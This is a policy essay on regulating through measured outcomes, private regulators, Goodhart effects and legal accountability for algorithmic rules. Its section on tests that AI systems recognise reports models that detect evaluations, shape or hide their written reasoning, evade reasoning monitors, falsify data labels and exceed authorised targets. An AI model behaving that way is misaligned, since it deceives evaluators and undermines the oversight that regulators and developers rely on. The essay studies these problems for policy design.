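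The threat of losing its licence may not deter a private regulator from leniency when the harm is a rare catastrophe. Suppose the target is a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000, and leniency raises this to 1 in 100. The lenient regulator would still have a 90% chance of getting through a decade without a catastrophe. If it could lose its licence only after a catastrophe, the expected penalty would be $400,000 a year, far less than the gain from leniency. The licence would have to be worth more than $500 million to deter it.

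The mortgage bonds were more like the catastrophe than the pavement injuries. Few borrowers defaulted while house prices were rising, so an official who judged the agencies by defaults in 2005 would have found little wrong. Then prices fell across the country and the bonds failed together. Better supervisors might have caught the agencies' bad methods, but only by examining the methods as well as the results.

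### Which safeguards need government to measure the outcome

Some of the proposed safeguards reduce the motive for leniency without requiring government to measure harm. SB 813 lets a company pay its verifier at market rates but forbids payment that depends on the result, though the company can still hire a more lenient verifier the next year. Ball suggests making private regulators' staff sell their shares in AI companies and capping the proportion who come from the industry. In a policy framework quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Anthropic suggests government or pooled funding so that evaluators don't depend on any one developer.

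Good evidence supports changing who pays private regulators. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment that assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories polluted less. But random assignment would remove the choice that Hadfield and Clark rely on to make regulators compete. A government could compromise by letting companies choose their regulator and paying a separate team to recheck a random sample of the regulator's work.

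Rechecking would show whether a private regulator had reported its tests honestly, but not whether the tests predict harm. This hardly mattered in Gujarat, because the auditors were measuring the pollution itself. It would matter for Hadfield's example of a target, that a model should not make it more likely that a private group could develop a biological weapon than existing tools already do. As with benchmarks, nobody can check tests for this target against real attacks.

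Other safeguards are meant to make revocation more effective. Under Ball's plan, a private body that lost its licence would take its clients' legal protection with it, so developers would have a reason to avoid a regulator known to be lax. But a careful developer could lose its protection because of someone else's conduct, and the commission might hesitate to remove protection from half the industry at once. Hadfield and Clark expect rival regulators to report cheating, and a regulator that had just lost a client to a cheaper rival would know what that client had been doing wrong. Hadfield and Clark would also limit regulators' market shares and make switching easy, so that no regulator became too large to close. Government would still have to decide whether the accused regulator had failed.

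Limits on market share are also hard to apply to the most advanced AI, which only a few companies build. Hadfield and Clark accept that two or three companies could not sustain a competitive market for regulators. Even with six developers and three regulators, each regulator would have about two clients, and losing one would halve its income.

The plan therefore suits harms that are common enough to count, such as road injuries or fraudulent payments, although companies may still find ways to improve the count without reducing the harm. A government could also charge companies directly for these harms, so private regulators would mainly add better methods of prevention. For rare disasters, government would need its own experts to judge the private regulators' tests, and a shortage of such experts is one of the main reasons for the plan. Hadfield replies that supervising a few licensed regulators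 takes a different kind of skill from regulating every developer, and perhaps less of it. She also accepts that the plan's integrity "rests entirely on the capacity of government" to regulate these private regulators. Her separate proposal for a national register of advanced models would help build that capacity, because developers would have to tell government in confidence what they had tested and what risks they knew about.

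## What happens when firms and AI systems optimise against the measure

A charge, a pass mark or a private regulator's target can apply only to what someone measures, and it often costs companies less to change the measurement than to reduce the harm. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people gain by changing it. It is named after Charles Goodhart, a Bank of England economist who argued in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down when policymakers use them for control.

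### Goodhart's law in a worked example

Take the company whose robots delay pedestrians by *h* hundred hours a week. It gains 10*h* − *h*²/2, in thousands of dollars, and the city charges it for the damage. Now suppose the city relies on the delay that the robots' own sensors record, and the company can keep an amount *g* out of the record. Its software might, for example, classify a pedestrian who steps aside as one who chose to stop. Hiding costs the company *c* × *g*²/2 in engineering time and legal risk, so the company keeps

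10*h* − *h*²/2 − *cg*²/2 − (*h* − *g*)²/2

A little more hiding costs *cg* per unit and saves *h* − *g* on the charge, so the company hides until *g* = *h*/(1 + *c*). A little more harm brings in 10 − *h* and adds *h* − *g* to the charge, so the company stops when those are equal. Solving the two conditions together gives

*h* = 10(1 + *c*)/(1 + 2*c*)

and measured harm of 10*c*/(1 + 2*c*). In the table, net welfare is the company's gain minus the pedestrians' true loss and the cost of hiding.

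| Cost of hiding | True harm | Measured harm | Charge paid | Net welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding impossible | 5 | 5 | 12.5 | 25 |
| *c* = 1 | 6.67 | 3.33 | 5.6 | 16.7 |
| *c* = 0.25 | 8.33 | 1.67 | 1.4 | 8.3 |
| Hiding free | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

As hiding gets cheaper, the figures improve while the harm grows. If the city compared a company with *c* = 0.25 to one with *c* = 1, the first would look twice as safe, although its robots cause 25% more delay. The charge still reduces harm unless hiding is free, because the company would choose a harm of 10 without the charge. But officials who trust the figures may drop other safeguards.

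Raising the charge on recorded delay does little to reduce true harm. At *c* = 0.25, even an unlimited charge would only bring it down from 8.33 to 8, because the company responds mainly by hiding more. Doubling the cost of hiding to 0.5 would instead bring it down to 7.5. AI could lower that cost if it makes tricks with measurements as easy to find as the statutory loopholes in Liu and colleagues' experiment.

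### A simulated market of learning firms

The company in this example already knows its best strategy, but the firms in Xufeng He's *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (2026) have to find theirs by trial and error and by copying profitable rivals. The paper simulates markets of 80 firms. In each period, a firm picks one of seven strategies, from generous over-compliance to open violation. The cheaper strategies mostly do more harm.

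The simulation compares an ambiguous rule with a "computable" one, which gives firms and officials a much more precise signal of how close conduct is to the limit. Three more regimes let the computable rule change. Each regime ran 30 times for 240 periods, and the table gives averages over the last 30% of each run. The harm and rule-change columns are indices with no natural unit.

| Regime | Firms just inside the limit | Firms over the limit | Harm | Rule changes |
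|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous, fixed | 36.7% | 22.3% | 0.175 | 0 |
| Computable, fixed | 41.1% | 27.1% | 0.202 | 0 |
| Computable, adjusted when harm or clustering rises | 40.9% | 22.4% | 0.194 | 0.244 |
| Computable, run by a learning regulator | 38.2% | 18.5% | 0.183 | 3.111 |
| Computable, with anti-gaming checks | 38.0% | 21.1% | 0.177 | 0.200 |

In the simulation, making the fixed rule computable drew more firms up to the limit and raised harm by 15%. Clustering near the limit rose both in firms' actual conduct and in the signal that officials see. The simulation tracks the two separately because more precise measurement can make firms look clustered when they have not changed their conduct.

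However, some of this result follows from the model's assumptions that computability also speeds up firms' adjustment, encourages copying and changes how much harm loopholes do. When only the precision of the signal improved, 37.6% of firms were just inside the limit and harm was 0.179, so precision alone had little effect.

The anti-gaming checks combined random variation in audits with an "outcome guardrail", which triggers action when a noisy, partly delayed signal of actual harm looks bad, even if the firm is within the limit. In a smaller set of runs, removing the guardrail raised harm from 0.177 to 0.197, while removing the random variation raised it only to 0.179. Simply auditing a third more often left harm at 0.196. The guardrail therefore accounted for nearly all of the reduction in harm. Even so, the two checks together only brought harm back to about the level under the ambiguous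 rule, and slightly more firms used the pure loophole strategy.

The learning regulator could tighten or relax the limit, raise or lower the audit rate, or do nothing. It used reinforcement learning to reduce a score that combined harm, audit costs, clustering near the limit and changes to the rules. It cut harm by 9% compared with the fixed computable rule and had the fewest violations, but it changed the rules about 13 times as much as the ordinary adjusting regulator. Xufeng He suggests that it may have been undertrained, and that its objective did not fully capture the value of stable institutions. If the objective did undervalue stability, the regulator had a Goodhart problem of its own, since it improved its score at the expense of stability.

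The simulation shows that firms which learn and copy one another can produce this pattern. Its percentages are not forecasts, because none of its parameters come from a real industry.

### Banks that measured their own risk

Banking provides field evidence. Banks must fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses when borrowers default. Under Basel II, an international agreement that Germany implemented in 2007, a bank with official approval could use its own model to estimate how likely each borrower was to default. A formula turned that estimate into a capital requirement that rose smoothly with risk, much like a loss function.

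Banks had a strong incentive to report a low estimate of default risk. For €100 million of corporate loans with a 2% chance of default, the Basel II formula required about €9.2 million of capital, assuming the bank would lose 45% of any loan that defaulted and the loans had two and a half years to run. If the bank's model put the chance at 1%, the requirement fell to about €7.4 million.

In *The limits of model-based regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022) used German loan records and found that banks systematically underreported risk, and did so more when they had more to gain. An earlier version of the paper put the gap between estimated and actual default rates at 0.5 to 1 percentage points. Loans made under the model-based approach defaulted more often and lost more money, yet the formula rated them significantly safer. The reform was meant to make capital respond to risk, but Behn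 and colleagues conclude that financial institutions' total credit risk rose.

A model can underestimate defaults without anyone cheating, especially when a financial crisis follows, but honest mistakes should not be larger at the banks that gain most from them. The banks also charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests they knew about risk that their reported estimates left out.

Large banks benefited at the expense of smaller ones. A sophisticated model costs roughly the same to build whether it covers a thousand loans or a million, so a large bank has more reason to build one. A complicated loss function for AI could favour large developers in the same way.

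In a later review, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2025) see advantages in simpler requirements such as a leverage ratio, which sets capital as a share of total assets whatever their risk. A 3% ratio requires €3 million of capital for €100 million of loans, and the bank has no default estimate to understate. But the bank can replace safe loans with risky, more profitable ones without needing more capital. The Basel Committee, which writes the international rules, has combined the approaches by keeping the models, adding a leverage ratio, and limiting how far a model can reduce a bank's requirement below the standard calculation. A regulator of AI could similarly combine a detailed score with a crude minimum requirement.

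The banking evidence applies most directly to measures that companies calculate themselves, such as the accuracy figures that the EU's AI Act requires or the Chinese chatbot tests. It applies less to harm that a city counts with its own cameras.

### Tests that cars and AI systems can recognise

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed official laboratory tests because their software detected the test, from signs such as a steering wheel that did not move, and turned the emission controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy in 2014 by driving cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment attached. Volkswagen admitted the deception the following year. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

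Volkswagen's engineers had to write that software, whereas an AI system can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it to. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. Nolan (2025) reported in *‘I think you’re testing me’* that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised when it was being tested.

The problem has since grown. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests for deception and sabotage by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator. The model's written reasoning expressed awareness of the evaluation in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. At maximum effort, Astra's rate was 50.6%.

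In a simulated research task run by Apollo, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. But Apollo had only three days for its tests, and it concluded that because Astra showed so much awareness of being evaluated, low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence of the model's alignment or misalignment.

OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the card reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz infers that future versions will always be aware of evaluations unless OpenAI changes course. The trend supports this prediction, but two successive releases are too few to establish that it will hold for every future version.

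A law based on pass marks becomes much less reliable when a model recognises most of the tests. A perfect score on 1,000 random tests, like the chatbot's, normally means that the failure rate is probably below about 0.3%. Suppose, pessimistically, that a test the model recognises provides no evidence about its ordinary behaviour. If the model recognised half of the tests, only 500 would count, and the limit would rise to 0.6%. If it recognised 95%, only 50 would count, and the limit would be about 6%. A regulator could offset moderate awareness by running more tests, but would quickly run out of useful ones as awareness approached 100%.

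The regulator would also need to know how many tests the model recognised, and the model's written remarks are not a reliable measure of that. OpenAI uses the broader term "metagaming" for reasoning about oversight or feedback outside the task, and warns that models may stop writing such reasoning down as training continues. Astra can also control its written reasoning much better than its predecessors. It followed researchers' instructions about that reasoning, such as avoiding certain words, in 60.9% of medium-length samples, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If a law capped the rate of *expressed* awareness, a developer could comply by training the model not to mention that it was being tested, and the model might still be aware of it.

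Evaluation awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. Some evaluators test whether models in simulated computer systems attack targets they have no permission to touch. OpenAI notes that if Astra attacks such targets only when it correctly reasons that they are simulated, the tests are weaker evidence that it would attack real ones. This offers limited reassurance, because in earlier security incidents other companies' models exceeded their permissions after wrongly describing parts of their environment as simulated.

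### Hidden tests and audits of outcomes

Keeping tests secret and changing them frequently stops developers from training on the answers, but a model may still recognise a new, secret test as a test. It may notice that a password has been left in an open file, or that every person in the scenario has a generic name.

Testers can make it harder for a model to recognise a test by building the test from real work. In an OpenAI simulation based on more than 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The improvement was far larger on a specially constructed test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did this in 48% of cases and Astra in none. The two tests measure different behaviour, so the contrast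 doesn't prove that Astra recognised the constructed test. Still, a regulator that could run only one of them should choose the simulation built from real tasks. Six days after release, OpenAI added a note to its system card saying that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

A regulator can also check what a system does in actual use during randomly chosen weeks. The system can't treat those weeks differently if nothing distinguishes them from the others, but inspectors would see users' private data and would need rules for handling it. Xufeng He recommends that officials choose whom to inspect at random, but that randomness should not create hidden legal requirements. Every robot operator would then know the law but not the date of an inspection.

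In the worked example, audits reduce true harm far more than a higher charge does. Suppose the city films the streets itself in one randomly chosen week out of ten and fines the company 20 × *g*²/2 for any delay it has hidden. Averaged over all weeks, this adds 2 × *g*²/2 to the cost of hiding, so *c* rises from 0.25 to 2.25. True harm falls from 8.33 to 5.9, whereas even an unlimited charge on recorded delay would only reduce it to 8.

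The city can do this because its cameras can see pedestrian delays on a public street. Bad loans may take years to default, by which time a bank may have paid out the profits and the managers may have left. For rare catastrophes such as an engineered pathogen, regulators have only the less certain methods.

### Licences that only compliant firms would want

A regulator could also try to make evasion unprofitable from the start. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, design licences for a regulator that can observe an AI system's outputs but can't inspect its workings. Each developer pays an entry fee and picks a licence from a menu. The licence sets how much the developer can earn based on the evidence about its system. The regulator designs the menu so that a non-compliant developer can't expect to recover its fee under any licence, while every compliant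 developer can profit from at least one.

Suppose the fee is $15 million, and a developer that passes a test can earn up to $250 million. If a non-compliant system has at most a 6% chance of passing, its developer can expect to earn no more than the fee and has no reason to enter. The developer of a compliant system with an 80% chance of passing can expect up to $200 million. The regulator doesn't have to know who is compliant, because only developers of compliant systems can expect to profit from entering.

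In general, the false-pass rate must not exceed the fee divided by the maximum revenue. If the market were worth $100 billion, a $15 million fee would require a false-pass rate of at most 0.015%, which few AI tests could demonstrate. The regulator could raise the fee instead, but that would keep out compliant developers who couldn't afford it.

The main theorem shows that this approach can't work for some legal requirements. A suitable menu exists if and only if the set of non-compliant evidence is closed (a technical condition about borderline cases) and convex. Convexity, which checklists often fail to satisfy, means that any random mixture of non-compliant systems must also count as non-compliant.

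Suppose the law requires a robot to behave safely in at least 90% of encounters with children and at least 90% with elderly people. One version of the software scores 100% with children and 80% with the elderly, and another scores the reverse. Both are illegal. But if the company picks one of them at random for each encounter, it averages 90% with each group and meets the law without improving either version.

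No menu of licences can handle this case correctly. The mixture's expected payout is the average of the two versions' payouts, so if neither version can earn more than the fee, the mixture can't either. The regulator must therefore either exclude a company that meets the law or admit one that doesn't. Singh and colleagues suggest prohibiting the mixtures as well, or replacing the checklist with a weighted average. Requiring a 90% average across the two groups would be enforceable, but it would legalise a robot that fails one elderly person in five.

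The mixture may not be a trick, since each elderly person faces only a 10% chance of unsafe behaviour, which is what the law demanded. A council that objects presumably cares about the quality of each version of the software, and could write a requirement for that into the law.

Singh and colleagues tested their scheme on image classifiers that had to tell land birds from water birds. The non-compliant developer's classifier often relied on the background, because 95% of the water birds in its training data appeared in front of water. The compliant developer trained its classifier to depend less on the background. As the evidence accumulated, the compliant developer's licence rose to the maximum of 250, while the non-compliant developer never recovered its fee of 15.

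The scheme assumes that developers respond rationally and know how their own systems behave. It also assumes that the evidence reflects behaviour in use, so a model that behaved well only when it recognised a test could earn a licence it didn't deserve, perhaps without its developer knowing. Singh and colleagues also show how a licence can depend on evidence gathered over time from a deployed service. Such evidence would reduce the problem, as long as the developer could not control which records the regulator saw.

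### Rules under the same pressure

Ordinary rules also invite gaming, as when the carmakers clustered at the steps of the Gas Guzzler Tax. Suppose the city replaced its charge with a strictly enforced cap of 5 on recorded delay. The company would then hide 5/(1 + *c*). True harm would be 7.5 at *c* = 1 and 9 at *c* = 0.25. Both are higher than under the charge, though different cost curves could reverse the order. The cap's one advantage is that recorded delay stays at 5 however much the company hides, so officials never mistake more hiding for progress.

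Ambiguous rules offer only modest protection against gaming. In Xufeng He's simulation, 83% of firms ended up with what the paper classes as edge strategies under the ambiguous rule, compared with 87% under the computable one.

Regulators can do more by banning gaming itself. American law already banned "defeat devices", equipment that makes emission controls less effective in normal driving, and this ban was the basis of the case against Volkswagen. It did not have to list the ways software might detect a laboratory test. A city could likewise combine its charge with a ban on designing robots to distort the record, and let courts decide what counts as distortion.

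Such a ban is harder to apply to evaluation awareness, because there may be no engineer who decided to deceive anyone. The legislature could define the offence by its effect, to cover any system that behaves materially worse in use than under test. Regulators would then need evidence from both settings, and the law would have to specify who is responsible when a model learns by itself to distinguish testing from use.

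## Accountability: notice, reasons, appeal and responsibility

People are ordinarily entitled to find out what the law requires before they act, to get reasons when officials decide against them, to contest the decision, and to have someone answer for errors. Legislatures and agencies often fall short on all four, so a fair test of a formula, model or benchmark compares it with how agencies actually perform.

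### Knowing the requirement beforehand

In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller described an imaginary king who tries to make law and fails in eight ways, and he drew a condition from each failure. Laws have to be general, published, clear, consistent with one another, possible to obey and reasonably stable. They should apply only to later conduct, and officials have to enforce them as announced.

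A published loss function can meet most of these conditions, although a formula with fifty terms is clear only to people with software that can evaluate it. A benchmark with secret questions can still give notice if the law states the harm and the pass mark, and the questions stay within the announced subjects. A driving test gives similar notice, because its syllabus is public even though the examiner's route is secret.

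Stability is the main difficulty for a law that updates itself. In the pedestrian-delay example, the charge could rise from $10 to $40 an hour in two weeks unless the city limited or delayed changes to it.

People can't find out what a reward model requires by reading it, even if it is published. *Technological Due Process* (Citron, 2008) quotes a Supreme Court opinion that likens unclear laws to Caligula's, which he posted in tiny writing where nobody could copy them. A file of a billion adjustable numbers is about as informative to read. But a company can use the published model to score a planned action before taking it, as the robot operators could. If an agency keeps the model secret to prevent gaming, companies lose this advantage.

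Software can fail Fuller's last condition, that officials follow the law as announced, even though it applies the same code to everyone, because the code may differ from that law. Colorado's benefits software had caseworkers record whether homeless applicants were "beggars", which Citron says no federal or state policy required. She argues that programmers routinely change rules when they translate them into code. The software then makes a new rule and decides someone's case in one step, without the public comment that should precede the rule or a proper hearing in the case.

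### A lender that scores 0.48

Suppose the law requires lenders to treat borrowers who fall behind on payments fairly. An agency trains a reward model on 20,000 files that its examiners have judged. The model estimates the probability that an examiner would find a lender's conduct fair, and any lender that scores below 0.50 pays $40,000. A small lender scores 0.48. The agency sends it a letter with the score, the cut-off and the amount due.

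Citron says adequate notice tells people what the issues are, what evidence the government has and how the agency decides. The lender can't tell from this letter whether the trouble was late phone calls, high fees or a mistyped record. Citron would require automated systems to keep an audit trail of the facts, who entered them and the rule applied at each step. The agency could supply the facts and the version of the model, but not the rule applied at each step, because a neural network has no list of rules.

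The agency could instead rerun the model with one fact changed. Suppose the score rises to 0.51 if the lender phones late payers after 10 days instead of 20. The lender then knows one way to pass next time, but not why 10 days is fair and 20 isn't.

A summary of the whole model might not help. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) argues that an explanation can't always meet both a set limit on complexity and a set limit on error, so a law that demands both may be impossible to obey. For example, a one-page scorecard might match the model's decision for 97% of lenders, but a lender that scored 0.48 could easily be among the other 3%.

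The EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions made with high-risk AI. Cardiff University's *AI regulation and the right to meaningful explanation* notes that an earlier text offered only a right to *request* one, but anyone can already make a request, and no one has to grant it. Even a right to obtain an explanation is incomplete unless the law limits how inaccurate the explanation may be.

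Once the lender's lawyer has the inputs, she could make several arguments:

- **The facts are wrong.** The agency's records say that the lender never contacted 14 borrowers, but the lender has recordings of the calls. With the records corrected, it scores 0.52.
- **The model contains a rule that nobody adopted.** Lenders with a single branch score 0.05 lower, whatever they do. The agency has in effect made a policy against small lenders without notice and comment.
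- **The cut-off ignores doubt.** If the scores are accurate probabilities, 48 of 100 examiners would have found this conduct fair.
- **The statute doesn't authorise the model.** Congress told the agency to prevent unfair treatment, and never mentioned a score.

The first argument is the easiest to win because it concerns this lender alone, and due process requires notice and a hearing before government deprives someone of a protected right (Zoldan 2023, *Due Process and the Right to an Individualized Hearing*). The second could help every single-branch lender, but proving it requires an expert and access to the model. The third has an obvious answer, since any cut-off has somebody just below it. It is really an objection to the sudden jump in the penalty at 0.50, which a gradual penalty would remove.

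### Error rates and the price of a hearing

Courts decide how much of a hearing the lender gets using a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 Supreme Court case about disability benefits. They weigh the private interest at stake, the risk of error and how far extra procedure would reduce it, and the government's interest, including the cost of that procedure.

Coglianese and Lehr (2017), in *Regulating by Robot*, expect machine learning to do well on this test in most settings. Before using a model, an agency can measure its error rate on test cases, and models may avoid some human prejudice and mistakes. Courts have accepted error rates of 3.3% and 4.4% but treated rates around 50% as a substantial risk.

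A model with a low average error rate can still be wrong often near the cut-off. If most lenders score close to 0 or 1, the model might disagree with examiners only 3% of the time overall, which is within the range courts have accepted. But among lenders that score 0.48, an examiner would disagree with the penalty 48% of the time. A court should therefore ask for the error rate near the cut-off. The agency could also send every lender that scores between 0.40 and 0.60 to a human examiner, which would add little work if few lenders fall in that range.

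Citron finds a different flaw in the *Mathews* test. Courts that apply it one case at a time count the whole cost of an expert and very little of the benefit. Suppose an expert charges $60,000 to examine the model in a dispute over $40,000. A court that looks only at this case would refuse the examination. But if the expert finds the penalty on single-branch lenders, the agency can correct it for everyone at almost no further cost. If the model had wrongly penalised 100 lenders a year, the correction would save them $4 million a year.

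A hearing may also offer less protection than it seems to, because hearing officers may trust a computer's answer even against contrary evidence, a tendency Citron describes as "automation bias". She proposes training them to expect errors and requiring them to explain in detail how far they relied on the software.

### What a court would review

American courts judge an agency's action on the grounds the agency gave when it acted, and they look for a rational connection between the facts it found and the choice it made. The record in the lender's case should therefore contain the lender's data, the exact version of the model, the test results, and an official's reasons for adopting the model and setting the cut-off at 0.50. If the agency asks an AI to write a justification after the lender sues, the court should ignore that justification.

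Coglianese and Lehr think agencies can usually satisfy a court by disclosing what the model optimises, how it does so and which data it uses. They point out that judges tend to defer to agencies on complex modelling. This deference makes sense when the question is how well the model predicts examiners, but less sense when it is whether phoning after 20 days is unfair, because no statistical test can settle that.

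The law has changed since 2017, when courts still deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute under a doctrine known as *Chevron*. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in 2024, so a judge would now decide independently what "fair" means in the statute. The judge might decide that the examiners had been wrong all along, in which case the model would be accurately predicting their misreading of the law.

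A court can't do any of this review if it can't examine the system. When someone asked Texas for the code of its benefits software, the state's attorney general ruled that disclosure would reveal confidential client information. Citron disagrees, because the code containing the rules held no personal data. An agency can reduce this problem by refusing to buy any model that a court isn't allowed to inspect.

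### When the next version scores the lender 0.51

Six months later the agency retrains the model, and the same records now score 0.51. Whether the lender should get its money back depends on whether the model *is* the law or only measures compliance with it.

If the law was "score at least 0.50 on version 1", the lender broke it, and version 2 is an amendment that applies only to later conduct. Fuller's condition against retroactive law supports this result. It also means that a lender whose score falls from 0.51 to 0.48 should owe nothing for what it did under version 1.

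If the law was "treat borrowers fairly" and the model only measured that, version 2 is more like a repaired speed camera. A driver fined because of a faulty camera should get the money back, even though the speed limit never changed. But a new score isn't necessarily more accurate. Suppose each retraining moves scores at random, with a standard deviation of 0.02 around the original score. A lender at 0.48 then has about a 16% chance of passing any one new version, and about an 82% chance of passing at least one of ten. If one passing score were enough for a refund, most lenders just below the cut-off would eventually get one.

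A workable statute could let companies rely on the version in force when they acted, and give refunds only where an update had corrected an identifiable error, such as the penalty on single-branch lenders. The agency would have to keep every old version so that courts could rerun the case.

### Has a legislature that enacts a learning algorithm decided anything?

The US Constitution gives legislative power to Congress. An agency may fill in the details of a law if Congress provides an "intelligible principle". The US Supreme Court's *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) restates the test, under which Congress must make clear the general policy and the boundaries of the agency's authority. The test is easy to pass. The Harvard Law Review's comment on the case notes that the Court has struck down statutes on this ground only twice, both in 1935. In 2025 the Court again rejected a challenge, and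 allowed the Federal Communications Commission to rely on a private administrator to help run a fund.

Coglianese and Lehr argue that machine learning easily passes the courts' test for delegating power, because it can't run without a precise objective, such as a loss function. Courts have accepted an instruction to act in the "public interest", so they should accept a measurable goal. Courts distrust delegation to private companies because companies have their own interests, but an algorithm optimizes only for the goal that officials specify. Officials can also reject its output or switch it off. Coglianese and Lehr compare the algorithm to the thermometer that food regulators use to find the best temperature for storing fish.

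The argument works well for a loss function whose weights Congress has written into the statute, since Congress has then settled most of the policy. It is weaker for the lender's model, because "agree with the examiners as often as possible" is a precise objective but doesn't specify how to treat phone calls or fees. Those choices are implicit in 20,000 judgements by examiners. A model of fairness also partly creates the standard it applies, unlike a thermometer, which measures a temperature that exists no matter who reads it.

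Coglianese and Lehr assumed that algorithms could not write rules from scratch, which is now out of date. In their example of "rulemaking by robot", people therefore write several draft rules. The federal workplace safety agency simulates how employers would respond to each draft, and software selects the one that best achieves the agency's goal. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) starts from the fact that AI systems can now do the research, analysis and writing that make up much of governance.

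A legislature that enacts a learning algorithm has made a decision if it has ruled out some outcomes. If a statute lets an algorithm set emissions limits at any level it calculates, legislators have chosen a goal and little else. If the statute lets the algorithm tighten the limit by at most 10% a year, they have decided next year's limit within a narrow range. But after ten years of maximum tightening, the limit would be about 35% of the original, so the statute also needs a cap on total tightening or a date on which the legislature must vote again.

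Agencies also face the "major questions" doctrine, which requires Congress to be especially explicit when it delegates a very important decision. The doctrine's future is uncertain. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held that a law allowing the president to "regulate" imports in an emergency did not authorise tariffs, as the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026) reports. The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) describes the doctrine as more tenuous after that ruling. Even so, an agency would be unwise to rely on a general power to "regulate emissions" to justify an algorithm that sets limits for the whole economy. Using a model to score small lenders is less likely to raise a major question, but a court could still find that the statute doesn't allow it.

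Caputo draws wider lessons from this body of law. Agencies know more than the legislators and judges who supervise them, and may pursue their own aims. AI systems pose the same two problems. Administrative law responds by limiting what Congress may delegate and by making agencies follow procedures that outsiders can check without expertise. Caputo would apply similar limits to AI. For example, an AI system could research and propose a threshold for dangerous capabilities, but an accountable person might still have to accept or reject it. The system would also have to consider public comments and respond to them.

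The comparison is useful but incomplete, as Caputo acknowledges. A president can dismiss the head of an agency and Congress can question her in public, and both sanctions work because she cares about her job and reputation. A model may not respond to either sanction, so sanctions have to apply to the people who approve and run it.

Cuéllar and Huq also see the opposite danger, that a legislature may decide too much. An ordinary statute goes out of date, and its failures push later legislators to reconsider it. A statute that keeps adapting may never create that pressure, so a coalition that lost power long ago could keep governing through it.

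### Who answers for an error

Suppose a contractor mixed up two columns of data, and 100 lenders wrongly paid $40,000 each. Congress can say it only set the goal, the agency can say it followed the model, and the contractor can say the agency approved its work. Cuéllar and Huq warn that officials could use an algorithm as a shield in this way, and insist that some people must accept responsibility for the coercive use of power.

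They expect the important human judgements to move to the design stage, where engineers choose the data and the goal long before anyone applies the law to a particular lender. The public may never see those choices. The drift they worry about could come from a badly specified reward or from outsiders manipulating the data. The law may also unintentionally harm a disadvantaged group if the programmers were careless or knew little about the people affected.

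A signature on each decision does little to fix this. An official who reviews 400 scores in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each and will probably approve nearly all of them. A better rule would make a named official responsible for each version of the model, with enough time and staff to test it and the power to withdraw it. The statute could also require the agency to refund wrongful penalties from its own budget. Refunds would not compensate a lender for lost customers. Suing for those losses would be difficult because American law generally shields the federal government from claims over policy choices, and adopting a model might well count as one.

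The four demands are easier to meet for some forms of law than for others. This is how the lender would fare under each:

| Form of law | What it can know beforehand | What reasons it gets | What it can contest | Who answers for errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge on measured harm | The formula | A calculation from its own records | The measurements | Whoever set the weights or took the measurements |
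| Fixed, published reward model | Its score | Which changes would have raised the score | The inputs, and with more difficulty the model | The official who approved the model |
| Rule that updates itself | Only the current requirement | The same, if the agency keeps old versions | The same, for the version then in force | Nobody, unless an official approves each update |
| Benchmark with secret questions | The subjects and the pass mark | The failed questions, once the tester retires them | Faulty questions or grading | The testing body |
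| Licensed private regulator | The regulator's requirements | Whatever the licence makes it provide | The penalty, if the licence allows an appeal | The regulator and the agency that licensed it |

Private regulation can include a right of appeal. A broker that FINRA penalises, for example, can appeal to the Securities and Exchange Commission and then to a federal court.

Cuéllar and Huq suggest that the law could include "tripwires" against abuse, such as suspending a new version that penalises three times as many lenders as the last one. They also suggest requiring a translation of the algorithm's standard into ordinary language and regular audits for bias, with repeal if the algorithm fails. Repeal would leave borrowers unprotected unless the statute had a fallback, such as returning cases to human examiners. They also imagine a federal agency that would test such systems and receive complaints.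 In the lender's case, an outside tester matters because the regulator would otherwise be checking its own model.

### Are officials any better?

Defenders of algorithms reply that the comparison overrates human government. Coglianese and Lai's *Assessing Automated Administration* describes well-documented errors and biases in how officials think, alone and in groups. Coglianese's *Administrative Law in the Automated State* (2021) argues that responsible use of machine learning might serve expert decision-making and democratic accountability better than the present system.

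Companies can query a published model before they act. Federal courts don't give advisory opinions, and although some agencies answer questions in advance, a company may wait months for a reply. The lender could run its plan for late payers through the model, see 0.48, and start phoning earlier. This gives the lender notice, provided that the agency stands by the version the lender used. Querying also helps with appeals, because the lender's lawyer can test how the model treats single-branch lenders, but it doesn't supply reasons or make anyone responsible. It also makes gaming easier, since a lender could try thousands of small changes to its records until it passed without treating anyone better.

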